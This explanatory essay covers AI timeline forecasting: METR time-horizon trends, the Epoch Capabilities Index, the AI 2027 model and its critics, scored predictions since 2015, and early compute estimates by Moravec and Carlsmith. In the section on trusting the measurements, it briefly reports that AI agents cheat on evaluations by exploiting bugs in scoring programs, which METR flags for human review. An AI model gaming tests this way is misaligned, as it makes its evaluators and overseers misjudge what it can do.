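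The two readings can be far apart. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers make *s* about 0.58. Following the same curve up to 95% gives a horizon of about two minutes, so the same model could be described as able to do five-hour tasks or as reliable on two-minute tasks. The two-minute figure is only an illustration, since METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure high reliability properly.

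A time horizon is easy to misread in other ways too. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and success rates on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also for people new to the work. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project may need much less time.

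### What the series shows

The 50% horizon has grown from seconds to days in about four years. The early values in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which re-measured both models on a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
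| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | |

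The last value comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figure second-hand from The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Other published doubling times differ mainly because their trend lines start in different years. In January 2026 METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days using data since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. METR rounds the longest to seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. All these figures draw on largely the same data, so the short ones are not independent evidence for each other.

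### How far to trust the measurements

METR says measurements above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 are unreliable. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model fails, and the best models now fail very few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the rest have estimated times. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide, and why METR's David Rein said, as Lee reports, that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The November update adds much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are also estimates.

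AI agents also cheat, for instance by exploiting a bug in the scoring program. METR flags suspicious runs for people to review, and has warned that an estimate can change several-fold depending on how it scores the cheating. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The move to Time Horizon 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, though neither model had changed. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January values are not final.

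Some critics think these problems make the series close to worthless. Witkin says in *Against the METR graph* that we learn "almost nothing" from the series about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers.

Errors in the human times have a limited effect on a forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating those times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings,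 which shifts a forecast by four to eight months.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the true trend is steeper than the measured one. Guessed times for long tasks could cause an error in either direction.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score on an arbitrary scale, like that of an IQ test. One benchmark is useful only for a limited period, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the maximum. To cover a longer period, the research group Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, based on which models do well on which benchmarks. This makes it possible to compare models that were tested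 on few of the same benchmarks.

Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian trade-press article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five of these points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, Epoch's 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and OpenAI's 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's recent figures. The agreement is mildly reassuring, since the index draws on many tests that METR doesn't use, but the five-point rule comes from the models METR measured. No score on the index corresponds to AGI, so a forecaster who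 uses it has to get a threshold for AGI from another source.

### From sixteen hours to a working month

A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a working month is about 167 hours. That is 10.4 times the 16-hour horizon that METR published for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, so reaching it would take about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4). At 89 days per doubling, this would take roughly 10 months, until early 2027. At one doubling every four months, it would take 14 months, until mid-2027, and at one every seven months, it would take 24 months, until the spring of 2028.

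The newest figures give a similar result. A 40-hour working week is about two doublings short of a working month. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend would reach a working month a little over seven months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, or about April 2027.

This calculation uses the 50% horizon and a target of month-long tasks. Naam estimates from METR's chart that Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours, and some people would want AI to manage projects that last a year. The table gives the wait in months from spring 2026 for each combination of reliability level and task length.

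| Task length and success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Working month, 80% | 4 hours | 5.4 | 16 | 22 | 38 |
| Working year, 50% | 16 hours | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| Working year, 80% | 4 hours | 9.0 | 26 | 36 | 63 |

Even the longest wait, 63 months, ends in the summer of 2031. Ten years of growth at the slowest of the three rates would take the 50% horizon past a thousand working years. So people who disagree about the doubling time are mostly disagreeing about which short timeline is right. Someone who expects AGI after 2036 must think either that the trend will break or that an AI with a long horizon on METR's tasks could still be far from AGI. Both views are reasonable, and extrapolating the trend can't show whether either is correct.

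### Where judgement comes back

Choosing a start date for the trend line means taking a view about what has changed in AI. A forecaster who uses the line from 2024 assumes that whatever sped up progress will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that it won't. The post estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been moving more of their computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers), and that the boost will fade once this takes up a sizeable share of the total. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

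Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to make the same choice in January 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She used her judgement to raise her median forecast to 24 hours, because the recent pace might be faster. By March she thought this much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

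The choice of success rate attracts more criticism. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar, because reliability is the main weakness of these systems and a graph of 50% success doesn't measure it. This is a good objection to describing a model as able to do 16-hour tasks, but a weaker one to the forecast. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so requiring 80% success, which cuts the horizon from 16 hours to four, delays the forecast by two doublings, or six to fourteen months. Marcus is right that nobody has shown the same for 95% or 99%. METR expects a similar trend there, which is reasonable, but there is little data to support it.

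The most difficult choice is what task length would amount to AGI, and the measurements help least with it. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate jobs with an eight-hour day. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

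If some necessary kind of work lags behind software by a factor of 100 and improves at the same rate, it reaches a given level 6.6 doublings after software does, a delay of 19 to 47 months. If it improves more slowly, or hardly at all, the software trend is of very little use for forecasting AGI. Naam thinks the companies' own research is such a case, with much shorter horizons and slower growth. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. There are too few tasks of this sort to measure a trend and extrapolate from it.

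The data can't show when the trend will end either. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. METR did not fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential. If it had, small differences in the data would have put the ceiling in very different places. So the exponential's good fit so far is weak evidence that the next seven doublings will come as quickly as the last seven.

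### The AI 2027 model

Some forecasters expect the trend to get steeper instead. The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, allowed for this by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. The next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

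4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a model that could manage only one-minute tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage week-long tasks. It depends only on the length of the first doubling and how quickly the doublings shorten. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the wait is 80 months, and if each takes 15% less, it is 27 months.

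Over short distances, it matters little whether growth is assumed to be steady or accelerating. If the time horizon starts at 16 hours and initially doubles every four months, it reaches a working month after 12 months with accelerating growth and 14 with steady growth. It reaches a working year after 21 and 28 months respectively. The two curves diverge widely only beyond that point, and few AI systems have been measured anywhere near that range. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the general point in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

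One argument for the accelerating curve is that doublings should get easier as tasks get longer. A person who can carry out a one-year project can probably carry out a two-year project without learning much more, while going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task may take a new skill. It is plausible that the same holds for AI, but this doesn't establish whether each doubling should be 5% or 15% quicker than the last.

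The best-known critique of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, a computational physicist who says he is no expert on AI. Much of his criticism is about the accelerating curve, which he thinks has neither a good theoretical justification nor a good fit to past data. Critics also objected that the model had no error bars on some of the assumptions that most affect its result. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, checked titotal's article for errors before it was published and had already released an updated model. titotal said the update dealt with some of his objections but that most still stood.

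Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but still the "least bad" timelines model available. Publishing it let others see where the forecast came from, criticise it and build on it. titotal wants a model to have a strong conceptual basis, or to have matched existing data, before anyone uses it to make decisions. Someone replying to Lifland asked whether any alternative model met that standard.

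Other readers disagree in the same way. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely a model must match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using imperfect models, but its author had found the accelerating curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

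Lifland's reply is a good defence of publishing the model, but it gives little support for treating the model's output as evidence that AGI is close. The forecasters judged that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last, which the data had not shown, and the code calculated what would follow. To that extent the forecast was a judgement like Simon's, though a much more explicit one, since an outsider could find the doubtful assumption and change it.

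Simon's forecast also took twenty years to fail, whereas people could start checking the AI 2027 curve within months. In August 2025 METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. When tdo (2025) posted the result on a forum in *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter called β-redex replied that the accelerating curve predicted four hours by the end of that year, and took the gap as strong evidence against the curve. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached only 27 minutes, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the curve. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which may explain part of the jump. The same curve looked refuted in August and nearly right the next spring, so the measurements are too noisy to distinguish steady growth from accelerating growth over a year or so.

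METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up now gives the AI Futures Project a more direct argument for acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote afterwards that the "intelligence explosion" seemed to be coming in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about it.

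## How dated predictions since 2015 have turned out

Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. If recent forecasters share his bias, their predictions about AI should also be coming true late or not at all. Enough predictions made since 2015 have reached their target dates to check this. Those about benchmark scores have mostly come true on time or early, while those about products and social effects have a much more mixed record. Most predictions of AGI itself can't be scored yet, because AGI hasn't arrived and their dates haven't passed.

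### Benchmark scores

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts about AI progress from Metaculus, which ran them as a tournament with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the forecasts for bias. Each forecast gave probabilities for a range of outcomes. If forecasters are unbiased, about as many answers should fall in the top fifth of their ranges as in the bottom fifth. Prieto found no evidence of bias across the questions as a whole. But AI did better on benchmarks than the forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of AI papers grew less than expected.

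The tournament is weak evidence, partly because the forecasts weren't very good. About 30% of them did worse than spreading the probability evenly over the range of answers. Some questions also had little to do with AI progress, such as a set about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

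In a later survey, around the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group seemed likely to overestimate progress.

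| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
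| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. People who answered late had an easier task, because OpenAI had already announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 72%. Even so, the forecasts were good for a year in which some scores more than doubled.

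More cautious forecasters have made larger errors in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Simon's chess prediction had a clear test and a deadline, like today's benchmark predictions. Recent forecasters have mostly been about right or too cautious on this kind of question, whereas his deadline was thirty years too early. But he was looking ten years ahead and most of them were looking one or two, so the comparison is a little unfair to him. Prieto found that forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead, but we can't infer much from that about ten-year forecasts.

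### Products and social effects

Predictions about products look more like Simon's. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. A program can read scans very well without being able to do the rest of a radiologist's job, so Hinton's prediction about the software was closer to the truth than his advice about training.

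The companies that promised self-driving cars for 2020 also set the date too early. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran the first regular driverless taxi service in the middle of a major American city. GM suspended the service in late 2023, after a car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and shut it down a year later. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

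The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept one of the longest public records of predictions about technology. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. After eight years, he concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "overall I was a little too optimistic", though many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. For example, he had said that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

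However, the format of Brooks's predictions makes them easier to get right. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the thing happens before that year, so it is correct even if the thing never happens. Brooks also judges the results himself.

Brooks's most doubtful prediction is about driverless taxis. In 2018 he said that before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area. Waymo's passengers already do this. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks doesn't accept that the cars are truly driverless, because Waymo employs people who can give them instructions remotely, and pays gig workers to do things like close a door that a passenger left open. The cars do depend on people. During a power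 cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they sent requests for confirmation at darkened traffic lights faster than Waymo's staff could answer, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. But Brooks counts Waymo-style services for another of his predictions, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028. If they count here too, his 2032 date was at least seven years too late.

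He was also too cautious about neural networks. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as a success, though he admits he had no idea they would be it. But language models are a form of deep learning, and he had expected the popular press to report by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over.

Brooks thinks people often wrongly assume that research, hype, large-scale deployment and the wider economy all move at the same speed. His explanation fits radiology and driverless cars well, but it doesn't fit AI companies' revenue, which grew almost twice as much as forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculated that starting from the correct $6.4 billion and assuming threefold annual growth, at the high end of what many of them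 were extrapolating, would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their own forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

A likely reason for the difference is that a company can sell software as soon as it is useful to somebody, even if it makes mistakes. But a driverless taxi has to cope with almost everything it meets on the road, and a hospital can't easily replace a radiologist with a program that does only part of the job. Forecasts of full automation are more like the predictions about driverless cars and radiologists, so the record of those predictions should worry people who make such forecasts.

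### The scenarios of 2021 and 2025

The best-known successful forecast by someone with a short timeline is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he "got it all right", then lists some exceptions. He was too cautious about two events. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he had predicted, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years before he expected. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen.

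This is impressive for a five-year forecast, but Scott Alexander, who runs Astral Codex Ten, is not an independent judge because he worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. The scenario is also subject to a selection effect, since people remember it because it turned out well. If enough people write scenarios, some will look prescient even if everyone is guessing.

*AI 2027* is a better test, because Kokotajlo was already well known when it came out in April 2025, and it contains checkable numbers. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the grade. The average over individual predictions was higher, at 75%.

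The 65% covers some large differences:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%. The starting point was 72%, so most of the predicted gain had not happened.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the graph the project had published. That graph contained an error, and compared with a typical run of the model behind it, the pace was 104%.
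- AI sped up research much less than predicted. A comment by one of the graders on Second Thoughts explains that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping to begin with.

They judged most of the scenario's descriptions of events to be on pace. One exception was the race between companies. They had expected the leader to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later put the gap at two months at most. A reader replied that they hadn't named the leader, which makes the estimate hard for others to check.

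By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. In November it said the speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam rates the scenario's accuracy much lower. He says that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted.

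Even the 65% grade is much better than Simon's on chess. He allowed ten years for something that took forty, so progress ran at 25% of his predicted pace. *AI 2027* allowed 21 months from its publication for AI to take over coding, at the start of 2027, and another 12 months for superintelligence. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 32 and the full 33 months become 51, so AI would take over coding in late 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. At Simon's 25%, the dates would be 2032 and 2036.

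If *AI 2027* is off by the same factor as Simon's chess prediction, superintelligence would still arrive within ten years of today. But this assumes that the later stages of the scenario are slow by the same factor as the first year. Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and 66 years after he made that prediction they still can't. No fixed factor would have corrected it, because the remaining problems were harder than the ones researchers had already solved.

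### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

Critics also point out how often these forecasters change their minds. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline in *AI 2027* roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when work on it began. By the time it was published, Astral Codex Ten was introducing it with "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025, then moved earlier again. In the table, "SAR" is the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder.

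| When | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Before the METR report | SAR | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model behind the December dates put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that change, and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives Lifland's figures.

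Sceptics emphasised the move towards later dates. In November 2025 Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. A year later Kokotajlo no longer agreed. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the AI 2027 project had complained in January that the press was misreporting its change of view, and said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

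Changing a forecast in both directions is not a fault in itself. If a forecaster can predict that next year's forecast will be earlier than today's, they should make the change now. So the probability they give today should equal the average of the probabilities they might give later, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(today) = expected value of P(later)

A good forecaster's dates should therefore sometimes move later and sometimes earlier, and a long run of changes in one direction is more suspicious.

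Large jumps can be reasonable too, if they follow surprising news. METR's report greatly surprised the project. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog gives Kokotajlo's August probability of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027 as 23%. Suppose that news with a 4% chance of arriving would raise this to 50%. For the average to stay at 23%, the absence of such news would have to lower it to about 22%. A forecaster could therefore jump 27 points and still be consistent.

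Zvi worries that some people are overreacting, but he also thinks many of them are making changes they should have made months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before the METR report. He is probably right that some of the jump was overdue, although both estimates rely on information from the same company.

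The November revision may also have gone too far. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true overall rate of progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. This uncertainty matters more because the project's earlier changes depended on the same quantity. In December 2025 the project moved its dates later, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In February 2026 it graded that speed-up as behind schedule, and in November as five months ahead. Forecasts that depend so heavily on something so hard to measure will keep moving by years, so any one of these dates is uncertain by at least that much.

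The Metaculus forecasts have been steadier, and the median date for the first general AI system barely moved between early 2026 and July. Over the previous six years, though, the forecast dates had moved closer by decades, if TechBullion's headline is right.

Ajeya Cotra also moved her forecast earlier, from one centred on the 2050s in her 2020 report to 2040 by 2022. The report estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that the 2050s no longer seem plausible, but that is a judgement about the future, so her original forecast doesn't yet count as a failed prediction. If these forecasters had a consistent bias in the early 2020s, it was probably towards dates that were too late, though they may instead have all become too excited at once.

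### From benchmark forecasts to AGI

Accurate predictions of next year's benchmark scores don't show whether short AGI timelines are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected them later. Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate, with the people who expected later dates slightly ahead by a margin that could easily be chance.

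People with long timelines don't always expect slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch contrasts him with Lifland and says a crucial difference between them is how informative they think benchmarks are about progress towards AGI. If both men would have predicted the same scores, those scores can't be evidence for one view over the other.

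The results since 2015 weaken the track-record argument, which assumes that AI forecasts tend to be too early. For benchmark scores in recent years, that has mostly been false, and forecasters have extrapolated measured trends a year or two ahead fairly well. But a forecast of AGI also needs an assumption about what high scores lead to, and forecasters have been much worse at predicting this, as they were with driverless cars and radiologists.

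Some dated predictions about AGI, or something close to it, can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the probability of that at about 6%. Marcus says AGI will not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 should be the most informative. Suppose it has a 60% chance of coming true on the project's view and a 5% chance on a sceptic's view. If it does come true, the odds in favour of the project's view should rise twelvefold (0.60/0.05). If it doesn't, they should fall by a little more than half (0.40/0.95). A miss would count against the project, but on its own would be far from enough to show that short timelines are wrong.

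## Whether computing power was the missing ingredient

The founders of AI may have been wrong simply because their computers were far too weak. This explanation suits people with short timelines, since computers are now enormously faster and weak hardware would no longer make forecasts wrong. At least some of the founders did underestimate how much computing power they needed. In 1961 Minsky said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704.

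Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power* excuses the early researchers because nobody then had any idea how much computing the brain does. But Hans Moravec, who worked on robot vision at Stanford in the 1970s, recalled in *Intelligent Machines* (1977) that many people in the early days suspected the machines were much too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. He wrote that they later stopped talking about it, partly because admitting the problem could make AI look impractical and cost them funding.

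### Moravec's factor of a million

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, estimated the gap between computers and the brain in two ways. One was to count neurons. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion and that each can switch on or off a thousand times a second, which comes to 40 × 10¹² bits per second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, processed about 10⁷ bits per second, and he put the gap at a factor of roughly a million.

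His other estimate came from vision. He reckoned that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this to 100,000 because a computer might not need to apply every operation to every part of the image.

He thought the industry could close the gap in about ten years. A small computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. If prices fell a thousandfold in a decade, as he expected, the same money would buy the equivalent of a million, enough to match a brain. He expected the software to follow, because researchers with fast machines could test ideas that had been impractical. He compared this to aviation, where engineers learned the details of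 aerodynamics after they had engines strong enough to get a bad aeroplane off the ground.

John McCarthy, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop and Moravec's adviser, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that existing computers might already be powerful enough if programmed well, and that the ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times the power. He also argued that if Moravec knew a brute-force solution, he could have demonstrated it. On Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image by brute force in about 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

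This is a good argument against the idea that only computing power was missing, because a weak computer with the right program and enough memory would still work, just slowly. It is a weaker argument against Moravec's claim about experiments. Researchers usually find the right program by trying many wrong ones, and someone who waits two days for each picture can't try many.

The later history mostly supports Moravec's view. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* reports that individual AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Computing got cheaper, but researchers had less money for each machine and bought cheaper ones. When the power available to them rose in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country. Chess had progressed earlier because large computer companies gave it special hardware. Moravec attributes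 the progress in chess to a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. The timing fits his theory well, though researchers' methods also changed in those years.

### How much computing the brain does

The most careful estimate since then is by Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, who consulted more than 30 experts. He measures computing power in FLOP/s, arithmetic operations per second, and asks how many would be enough to do any task the brain can do. His main method is to estimate the cost of imitating the signals between neurons:

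- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons.
- On average, each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
- Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%. Both estimates assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

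Moravec's figure of 40 × 10¹² falls inside Carlsmith's range partly by luck, because two differences between their estimates roughly cancel. Moravec assumed a neuron switching rate a thousand to ten thousand times higher than Carlsmith's, but left out the thousand to ten thousand synapses that each neuron has.

In 1998 Moravec made another estimate of the brain's computing power, starting from the retina. He thought the retina performed a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, which makes 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Carlsmith objects that the retina does a lot more than this, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Scaling up from neural networks that predict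 the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. He treats that as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because those networks may use more computation than necessary.

### From the PDP-10 to GPT-4

A computer with as much computing power as the human brain could run a program as capable as a person, if such a program existed. Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it once, because training runs the network an enormous number of times.

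Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A 1960s machine doing a million operations a second would have needed 2 × 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 600 billion years, which is more than 40 times the age of the universe. So even with complete instructions for building GPT-4, Minsky could not have trained it, and his computer's memory would have held only a tiny fraction of the network.

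Newer models have used much more computing power. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is 25 times as many as for GPT-4, and would have taken the 1960s machine 16 trillion years. Developers seldom publish these numbers, so the figures for both models are outsiders' estimates.

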